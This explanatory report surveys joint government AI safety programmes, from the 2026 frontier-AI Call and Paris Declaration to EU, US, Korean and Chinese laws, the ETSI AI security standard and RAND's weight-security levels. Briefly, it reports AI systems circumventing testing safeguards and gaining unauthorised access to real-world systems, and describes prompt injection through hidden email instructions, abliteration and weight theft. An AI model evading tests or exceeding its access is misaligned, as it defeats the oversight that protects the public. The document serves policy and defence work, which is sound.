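# Joint government programmes for AI safety and security across the development lifecycle

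## What a joint programme is and which stages of AI development it covers

In a joint government programme for AI safety and security, two or more governments require, fund or carry out protective measures on AI models. These measures can apply at any stage of the lifecycle, from a developer's first design decisions to the model's withdrawal. The main concern is frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines them by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so a frontier model can lose that status within a year.

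A company can train a model in one country, rent the chips in another and sell access almost everywhere, and a thief can copy the finished model across a border. A national rule covers only some of this activity, so governments have a practical reason to act together. Joint action is slower, though, and each government has to accept a text or a test that it did not write alone.

### Forms of joint action and the bodies behind them

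The lightest form of joint programme is a non-binding declaration of a shared aim. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The President of the Republic of Finland published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

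Co-signed guidance is just as voluntary, but it sets out what developers should do. The leading example is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released on 27 November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries signed it, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The signatories include every G7 member as well as Chile, Nigeria and Singapore, but not China.

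In joint testing, public bodies from several countries run the same tests on the same model and compare results. With pooled funding, several governments pay into one budget for research or testing. Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts results or certificates that another authority has supervised, so the developer avoids a second round of testing. A treaty binds the states that ratify it and usually takes the longest to agree.

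Qiao and colleagues, writing for a programme of the World Internet Conference, used public information up to the end of August 2026 to score 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI risks. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The scores cover only published arrangements, and Qiao and colleagues warn against reading them as a ranking. Still, the scores suggest that many governments have set up an office for AI risk before acquiring the means to check a model, and countries could share the work of checking.

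Several kinds of body do this work:

- AI safety or security institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and research how to test them. Ten government members belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which until December 2025 had the plainer name of International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
- Cybersecurity agencies, such as the NCSC and CISA, advise on protecting models, data and computers from attack.
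- Standards organisations write the technical documents that companies and regulators refer to. ISO and IEC work worldwide, and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, works mainly for Europe.
- Regulators enforce law, either across the board or in one sector such as medicine.
- Outside evaluators are companies, non-profit groups or academics who test a model that they did not build.

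### Safety, security and the words around them

AI safety means preventing harm from what a model does or from what people use it to do. AI security means protecting the model, its data and its infrastructure from theft, tampering and attack. *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, distinguishes between the two. It describes a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. It describes a secure system as one that maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use.

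AI safety concerns what a model does, such as giving a user dangerous instructions, while AI security concerns protecting the model and the servers it runs on from attackers. A model can have either problem without the other, but the two overlap when a thief takes a model and removes its safeguards. The distinction also determines what a document covers. For example, NCSC and CISA ask developers to carry out security evaluations before release but put safety tests outside the scope of their guidelines, so a developer could follow the guidelines fully without testing for safety. Some governments now use "AI security" for risks to national security, such as help with weapons, which other governments classify as safety risks.

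Four more terms describe how measures take effect. A safety protocol is a written procedure that sets out what a developer must do, when, and who decides. A standard is an agreed document of requirements or methods that is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Law creates duties that a state can enforce. Conformity assessment means checking, by test, audit or inspection, whether a product or organisation meets a standard.

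One British text has already passed through some of these forms. In January 2025 the UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). In it "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but the whole code is voluntary, so ignoring a "shall" does not in itself break the law. ETSI built on the code in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which it adopted as a European Standard in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting national standards. A separate ETSI document covers conformity assessment, which checks whether the requirements are met. That document was still in development in January 2026, according to the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

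### The life of one frontier model

A company building a new general-purpose model first decides how large the model will be, what it should do, how much computing power to use and which dangers to plan for. The most likely failure at this stage is that nobody writes down what result would make the company stop, and the question comes up again months later, when a launch date has been set. An outsider can ask to see the dated plan. Qiao and colleagues want developers to set capability thresholds in advance for dangers that are widespread and hard to reverse, and to keep the option of shutting a system down.

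Next the company gathers web pages, books, computer code, and examples that people write for training. Some of this data may be poisoned, meaning an attacker has planted material to corrupt the model's later behaviour. The UK government's code warns that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if they discover it at all. It therefore recommends that they record at least where the data came from, such as the address of each scraped page, and when they obtained it. If someone later reports a poisoned site, an auditor can search those records for it.

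Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, first on most of the data and later on narrower material that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Thieves may copy the weights, insiders may tamper with them, and the model may learn behaviour that nobody intended. NCSC and CISA ask developers to compute cryptographic hashes of the weights and datasets as soon as training ends. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. An inspector can use the hash to confirm that the model on sale is the one that was tested, but not to judge whether the model behaves well.

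During testing, staff and perhaps outsiders measure what the model can do and try to break its safeguards. A test can miss a danger, and the model can interfere with the test. The September 2026 Call said that capable systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards". NIST also cautions that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks in real use. Outsiders can repeat the tests if they have enough access. Otherwise, they can read the test records and ask whether, as NIST advises, the people who checked the model were separate from the people who built it.

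Many developers use a new model for their own programming and research before releasing it to the public. A fault at this stage can damage the company's own systems, including those that will train the next model. Outsiders see almost nothing of this internal use, so they depend on logs and access records that the company hands over voluntarily or because it is required to.

Companies release models in two main ways. They either keep the weights and sell access through an interface or publish the weights for anyone to download. Users may find ways around the safeguards in both cases, but only a company that kept the weights can withdraw the model or repair it for everyone. After release, independent researchers can test the public version and compare its behaviour with the company's published claims.

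While the model is in operation, the company monitors how people use it, fixes faults and edits the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each user's request). Small changes can alter the model's behaviour in ways the original tests did not cover. The UK government recommends keeping an audit log of such changes, which an inspector could compare with the dates of reported incidents.

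At retirement, the company ends the service and deletes or archives the model's weights and data. The main risk is a forgotten copy. A deletion record is easy to check, but it does not prove that no copy survives. If the weights have been published, the developer can withdraw little more than its own support for the model.

### Where official frameworks draw the lines

We chose these eight stages for convenience, and official documents divide the lifecycle differently. The UK government acknowledges in its code that international frameworks have "no consistent view" of what the lifecycle contains. Their divisions range from three stages in the Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* to eight headings in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from four governments' security agencies led by the US National Security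 Agency (NSA), sets out NIST's six stages. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists seven in the current text of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists a different set of seven in *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations*.

| Issuer | Stages | Where testing before release sits | Retirement |
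|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Government | Discover; operate; retire | Within "discover" | Own stage |
| NCSC and CISA | Design; development; deployment; operation and maintenance | Under deployment | No stage |
| UK government | Design; development; deployment; maintenance; end of life | Mainly under development | Own stage |
| NIST | Plan and design; collect and process data; build and use model; verify and validate; deploy and use; operate and monitor | Own stage | No stage |
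| OECD | Plan and design; collect and process data; build or adapt models; test and validate; deploy; operate and monitor; retire | Own stage | Own stage |
| FDA | Planning and design; data; model building and tuning; verification and validation; deployment; operations and monitoring; real-world evaluation | Own stage | No stage |
| ISO/IEC | Inception; design and development; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; continuous validation; re-evaluation; retirement | Own stage | Own stage |

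The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. A medical regulator cares about performance in real patients, while a data specialist distinguishes stages that others merge. ISO/IEC (2023), for example, has a separate ten-stage lifecycle for data that treats retiring the data and retiring the system as different steps. The lists also change over time. In 2019 the OECD named four phases and treated retirement as a decision that could come during operation. Its 2024 revision has seven, including retirement. An annex to the 2022 ISO/IEC standard matches the standard's stages to the OECD's definition, which the OECD has since rewritten. NIST also adapted its stages from OECD work, and it has announced a revision of its whole framework in a note on *Audience* (2023).

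Mapping one list of lifecycle stages to another can lose detail. ETSI kept the five British phases and added a note that maps them to four ISO/IEC stages, combining design and development into one. The mapping omits verification and validation, which ISO/IEC treats as a separate stage, because the British scheme covers testing under development. A company that files its test evidence by ETSI phase would have to re-sort it for an assessor who uses the ISO/IEC stages.

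The lists all fit frontier AI poorly in two ways. First, none has a stage for a developer's internal use of a model before release. The UK code still covers this use, because a company that deploys its own model in-house counts as both developer and operator and has the duties of both. Second, the lists describe AI systems, but one frontier model may be used in thousands of systems. A bank that builds a customer service tool on such a model is at the design stage of its system when the model's developer is well into the operation stage.

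Lifecycle frameworks place fine-tuning after release in different stages. Suppose a company puts a model on sale in March and in June trains it further on a small dataset to make it better at programming. The OECD's scheme puts adapting an existing model in the same phase as building one, so the June training comes before a testing phase. The FDA also places tuning with model building. NIST lists recalibrating models among the tasks of operation, and the ISO standard *AI system life cycle processes* groups retraining needs with monitoring and maintenance. NCSC and CISA divide the work among three of their four stages, with the choice to fine-tune under design, the record of the fine-tuning data under development, and the resulting update under operation.

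The UK code places the environment for tuning under development and the finished update under maintenance. At the maintenance stage, it recommends but does not require that developers treat a "major" update as a new version and test its security again. Its glossary does not define "major". Four months later, the NSA and its partners, including Britain's NCSC, wrote that verification and validation are necessary each time new data or user feedback enters the model. By that standard, the June update needs testing whatever its size. Under the UK code, the company could call the update minor and skip the repeat security testing while still following the code's recommendation.

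Two governments that agree developers must test "before deployment" may still disagree about when that duty applies, because one can regard an updated model as a new product and the other can regard the update as maintenance of an old one. They could avoid this dispute by tying the duty to an event, such as any change to the weights. But developers change weights often, so the governments would still have to decide which changes are too small to count.

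## How joint commitments become duties for AI developers

A company has a legal duty to test a model, at any stage, only when a state imposes that duty, gives an official the power to check and sets a consequence for failure. The signatories of the 2026 joint texts describe what developers and governments should do, but only national law can give those statements legal force, and no authority can fine a developer for ignoring the texts themselves.

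### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. Its signatories make one request of companies, one of governments and one of the UN's member states.

The leaders want companies to develop "transparent safety protocols", with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks. A company cannot put itself under a legal obligation, so someone else would have to make the testing mandatory, and the leaders do not say who.

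Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The most tentative request is to UN members, who should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

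The leaders name only one lifecycle stage, testing before deployment. Yet they warn in their preamble of AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A model can do that while its developer is still testing it, so a duty to finish testing before release would not by itself prevent the harm.

The version that the President of the Republic of Finland published carries 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. It remained open for endorsement, and one more country had joined by the next day. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) gave the number of countries as 26 on 25 September. The latest count is about 30 on 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

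The US and China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, did not sign at the launch. The UK, Japan, India and France did not sign either, as Stanciuc noted on 22 September, although France had joined by 24 September. The UK's absence was awkward because Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

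### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, seven weeks after the September Call, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at which companies signed a text alongside governments. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the title *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which is less easy to confuse with the September Call.

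In the first of the declaration's three parts, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that act autonomously or escape human control. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository. They leave its contents open, saying only that it "could" include test protocols, benchmarks and results.

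The part on responsibility contains most of what the developers promise:

- They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices.
- They will install fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use.
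- They will work on a governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight.

Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration" (altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests), but they do not promise any measure against it. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

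In the last part, the signatories support rapid alert systems and a shared way of classifying incidents, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments promise whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from legal or professional retaliation.

The companies' testing commitment is weaker than what the leaders had requested in September. In the Call, the leaders wanted mandatory testing before deployment, but the companies agreed only to support evaluation where appropriate, and a developer could cite "existing practices" as a reason to change nothing. The shutdown commitment goes further than the Call. It covers training and internal use, which the Call leaves out, and an inspector could check it by asking the company to show the mechanism working.

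The declaration connects to national law through a clause that commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, across the model lifecycle and under those authorities' oversight. A developer therefore has nothing to comply with under this clause if its country's authorities have not established or recognised any standards.

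Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed on the day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the French and Dutch texts add "verification" to that list.

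US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the US did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### The G7 and its earlier voluntary schemes

The Paris signatories cite two older schemes as groundwork. The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, developers have been able to publish reports on how they follow the code. The number of organisations doing so rose from 19 in April 2025 to 31 in October 2026, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

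Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The G7's digital ministers made commitments on AI safety in the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), which they agreed in Paris on 29 May. The G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June, joined by executives of frontier AI companies (Brookings, 2026). The leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026).

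A US export control on two frontier models was the immediate cause of that scheme. Days before the leaders' statement, Anthropic had closed access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, because the US government had demanded that no foreigner use them. The US had acted alone, while the G7, which has no formal powers, could only discuss the matter.

The digital ministers met again online on 20 October, and France, as chair, issued a statement on the security of frontier models. A chair's statement summarises a discussion, so it commits members to less than a declaration they have all adopted. According to 春夏冬, the editor of a Japanese news site, who worked from the Japanese government's provisional translation, the ministers discussed measures that providers could take at every stage of development, including before a model goes on the market and while it is there. They also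 saw a need to coordinate the sharing of information about risks and incidents.

The ministers preferred existing bodies to new ones. The statement mentions the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the standards organisations, an OECD working party and the Hiroshima reports. The ministers also considered a dedicated high-level group, because the G7 now splits the subject among four channels: digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and foreign ministries. They did not decide to create it.

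### A narrow programme between two countries

The UK and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026. They had first agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out work in three areas.

Canada and the UK will collaborate on "interoperable" standards, so that each can recognise good security practice under the other's standards, and will choose priorities for common international ones. They will share more information about AI security, and will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the US, Australia and New Zealand. They will hold regular technical exchanges about frontier capabilities and test methods. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations between the Canadian AI Safety Institute and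 the UK AI Security Institute.

Ministers can start work on a programme this small without waiting for thirty governments to agree on a text. The two institutes have already worked together for two years and have a secure channel for confidential findings. But the partnership places no duty on any developer. If the institutes agree on a better test, they still need a company's permission to run it, unless a law in either country gives them a right of access.

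The UK began a similar arrangement with Norway a month later, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AI Norway, a hub within the country's digitalisation agency, will seek closer cooperation with the UK institute on testing models. The statement is non-binding, and the two governments plan to set out the details in a memorandum of understanding, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).

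### What binds developers at home

Binding duties come from a few EU, national and state laws. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and China's interim measures for generative AI services date from August 2023. The US federal government has relied on an executive order of June 2026 and on the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026.

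| Instrument | Whom it covers | Stages | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Companies placing models on the EU market, with extra duties for the riskiest models | Development, testing, release and operation | European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Planning, testing, internal use, release and operation | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
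| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Planning, testing, release and operation | Office within the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (safety duties) | Operators of AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power | Whole lifecycle | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for defying an order |
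| China's interim measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Training data, launch and operation | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries | Orders to correct or suspend the service; fines under other laws |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government | None in the voluntary framework |
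| White House Accord | Companies that agree to it | Company-wide internal controls | Outside auditors whom the companies hire | None for breaking a voluntary commitment |

These laws apply to companies that do business in a jurisdiction, whether or not anyone has signed an international text. Google and Meta did not join the Paris Declaration, but each must follow the AI Act if it places a general-purpose model on the EU market.

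The EU's AI Act states its duties for the riskiest models in general terms. A provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The code of practice for general-purpose models, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. A signatory writes a safety and security framework, assesses the model against it and sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. The code also calls for independent external evaluators, except in cases such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

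The EU's code is voluntary, but it has a legal function because a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses must prove compliance in some other way. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still meet the Act's requirements.

The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. For a developer that depends on European customers, a recall could cost more than a fine. The weak point is that the duties depend on placing a model on the EU market, so a developer that keeps a model for its own research outside Europe may have no duties under the Act.

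California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about complying with it.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not require outside evaluation, so a developer could lawfully report that there was none. Unusually, the law also covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use.

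New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, presented the RAISE Act as building on California's framework. The final version imposes similar duties to publish and report, and adds a state office dedicated to oversight. The two laws are similar enough that a developer can use much the same documents for both. Both face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

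South Korea's act comes closest on paper to covering the whole lifecycle. Operators of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The penalty is far weaker, because the ministry can fine an operator that neglects these duties only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

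China controls the launch most tightly. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The interim measures also cover the legality of training data and the handling of illegal content during operation. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a frontier developer's internal use. Much of the assessment concerns prohibited content, so a model could pass without anyone measuring its ability to carry out a cyberattack.

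A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million (0.005% of turnover) per violation in California and about $20,000 for defying an order in South Korea. Fines as small as the last two cannot deter a company of that size on their own, so the Californian and South Korean laws depend on publicity, lawsuits and the company's wish to stay on good terms with the regulator.

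US federal policy combines voluntary arrangements with occasional compulsion. The June executive order lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access did not return until 1 July. Fortune (2026) described the administration as restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems "with few rules or transparency". Developers therefore have a strong reason to volunteer, but they cannot look up what they must do to avoid a ban.

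The White House Accord sets more specific dates. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The companies also select the auditors, which creates a familiar conflict of interest because the auditors depend on the companies they inspect for income.

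Of these six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the declaration in Paris. Google and Meta declined that declaration, which foreign governments had signed, but accepted commitments to the US government. One explanation is that the US government, unlike the governments that signed in Paris, can restrict their exports.

### Whether voluntary texts change anything

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Declaration is too weak to be effective. The declaration sets no shared risk limits or penalties, and developers can decide for themselves when independent evaluation is "appropriate".

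The record of the older schemes partly supports this objection. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted only twelve with published safety policies in 2025. The signatories that published nothing faced no penalty. The growth in Hiroshima reporting shows that more organisations are willing to describe their practices, but not that any of them changed how they build models.

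Defenders of voluntary texts reply that such texts become the template for law, and their best example is California. In the opening findings of SB 53, legislators noted that publishing a safety framework was already an industry practice among major developers, though not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. They then made the practice compulsory for large developers. The law took effect about nineteen months after the Seoul summit. The EU's code of practice, drafted after the summit, also centres on safety frameworks written by companies.

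Not every legal duty on AI developers grew out of the Seoul commitments. EU lawmakers settled the core duties of the AI Act in December 2023, before the Seoul summit, and China's measures are older still. In California, legislators might have copied existing company practice without any international text, because several companies had begun publishing safety frameworks before the summit. Seoul probably led more companies to follow that practice, which made it harder for the industry to argue that a legal duty was unworkable.

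A law that copies a voluntary text also copies its gaps. The Seoul commitments let companies set their own thresholds, and California's law still does. If legislators model a law on the Paris wording, it could contain a duty to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", which would be very hard for a regulator to enforce. The shutdown clause would be a better starting point, because compliance depends only on whether a company has a working shutdown mechanism.

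The export control of June 2026 shows that a government can act quickly when it already has the legal power. But the control removed two models for less than three weeks and left no test, standard or procedure that another government could reuse. Joint texts, by contrast, can give legislators in several countries the same wording to start from, but they don't bind a developer unless one of those countries has or passes a law that applies.

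## Security requirements from design to retirement

Governments have made more progress on shared cybersecurity requirements than on other parts of joint AI work. In about two years, guidelines from national cybersecurity agencies became a European standard with numbered provisions that a law or contract can cite.

### From guidelines to a European standard

NCSC and CISA published the 2023 guidelines with 21 other agencies, and companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contributed. The text describes a well-run provider in the second person, as in "You treat logs as sensitive data". Such sentences work as advice, but an auditor would struggle to use them to pass or fail a company. The agencies also assigned most of the work to a single "provider", though they acknowledged that many providers now build on models, data and services from other companies.

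The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* (2024) turned the guidelines into a draft code and asked for comments over 12 weeks. Of the 123 responses, 80% supported the government's approach and 11% opposed it, according to NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. Respondents mainly wanted more help with putting the code into practice, so the government commissioned an implementation guide. It also added a principle on disposal, which the 2023 guidelines had mentioned only in passing. The final code assigns main responsibility for most of its principles to developers, system operators (organisations that run a model in their own infrastructure) or data custodians (those who control permission to use the data).

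The government then took both documents to ETSI, which published the code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. The specification's 13 principles break down into 72 items that a company can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) followed in May and gives examples of how to meet each provision. The specification became a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025.

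The European Standard hardly changed the wording of the British code. ETSI removed references to British data protection guidance and noted that a developer can be a "provider" under the EU's AI Act and an operator a "deployer". It also extended the definition of operators to cover organisations that maintain a system. The document's status changed more, because national standards organisations reviewed the text and voted to approve it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. NCSC had given alignment with the AI Act as a reason for seeking the upgrade.

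Estonia's version of the ETSI standard took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its own a week later. The Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation linked to the standard, so for now companies adopt it by choice or because a customer insists. ETSI plans a report applying the principles to generative AI, including deepfakes and confidentiality (ETSI, 2026). In May 2026 ETSI published a further specification, TS 104 033, on the security of AI computing platforms.

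The UK government promised to update its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to match the ETSI standard based on it, but has not yet done so. In January 2026, techUK expected the update soon, but in May the code's web page still listed no changes since publication. The two texts are similar enough that the delay does little harm yet, but each ETSI revision would widen the gap.

### What the standard requires

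The ETSI standard keeps the British code's "shall" and "should", and much of its practical effect depends on which of the two words applies.

At the design stage, developers and operators must carry out threat modelling, which means working out who might attack their system, how, and with what result. ETSI recommends covering attacks specific to AI, such as model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive training data from the model's output. Developers and operators must repeat the analysis whenever they add or change a setting, at any stage of the lifecycle.

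The design rules also cover agents, meaning AI systems that take actions in other software. An agent may have only the permissions its function needs, and the company must assess the risk of granting them. For example, an assistant that books meetings needs access to the calendar but not the payroll. If an attacker hides instructions in an email that the assistant reads, the damage is then limited to the calendar. NCSC and CISA had similarly advised providers to restrict the actions a model can trigger and, if necessary, to add fail-safes that do not use AI.

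**Supply chain and data.** A downloaded model can contain code that runs when someone loads it. NCSC and CISA therefore tell providers to treat third-party models as untrusted code, scan them and open them in isolation. ETSI's rules require companies to check outside components for risks specific to AI and to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. An operator that chooses a poorly documented component must justify the choice in writing, for example by explaining that no other supplier exists.

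The NSA and its partners went further on data in *AI Data Security*, which addresses three dangers: weaknesses in the data supply chain, malicious changes to the data, and drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually becomes less like its training data. Their remedies include digital signatures on datasets, which let later users detect any changes made after signing but not data that was already poisoned.

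**Assets and access.** Companies must keep an inventory of their models, data and other AI assets, and must track versions. NCSC and CISA count assessments of a model's unsafe capabilities as assets, since these assessments are useful to an attacker. Developers must keep development and tuning environments separate from other systems and give each person only the access their job requires. If they offer the model through an interface, they must also defend it against abuse, for instance by limiting how fast a customer can send requests.

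ETSI requires a security assessment of every model before release but only recommends using independent testers. Operators must log what the system and its users do. ETSI only recommends that they analyse those logs for breaches or unexpected behaviour, so an operator could meet the logging requirement without reading them.

Developers must supply security patches "where possible" and have a plan for when they cannot. When a company retires a model, it must involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The principle's title mentions models, but that provision does not name the weights or require proof that the deletion worked.

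### Why stolen weights defeat later safeguards

The weights of a frontier model can fill several terabytes, and they contain nearly everything the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and computers to run the model.

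After release, a developer applies most of its safeguards on its own servers, where it filters requests, suspends abusive accounts and repairs faults. These safeguards do not affect someone who steals the model's weights and runs a copy elsewhere, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The copy keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can remove this with further training. Tests before release also lose much of their value, because they were run on a model with safeguards that the thief's version no longer has.

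RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, involving models from Meta and Mistral. Once a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights, guarding particular copies is pointless, so the developer needs to assess the model's dangers before deciding to publish.

Attackers can also imitate a model without access to its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Guarding the weights does not stop this, so the interface also needs controls, such as the request limits in the ETSI standard.

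### Matching defences to attackers

RAND's report gave companies and governments a common scale for rating how well a developer protects its weights. RAND defined five classes of attacker by the resources behind a single operation, and a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop | Upper end of the operation's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
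| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

To decide which defences belong at which level, the researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to score how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence becomes necessary at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it counters. For example, if reading data from a computer's electrical emissions scored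 1 for a criminal gang and 3 for a state agency, shielding against it would be unnecessary at SL3 but necessary at SL4.

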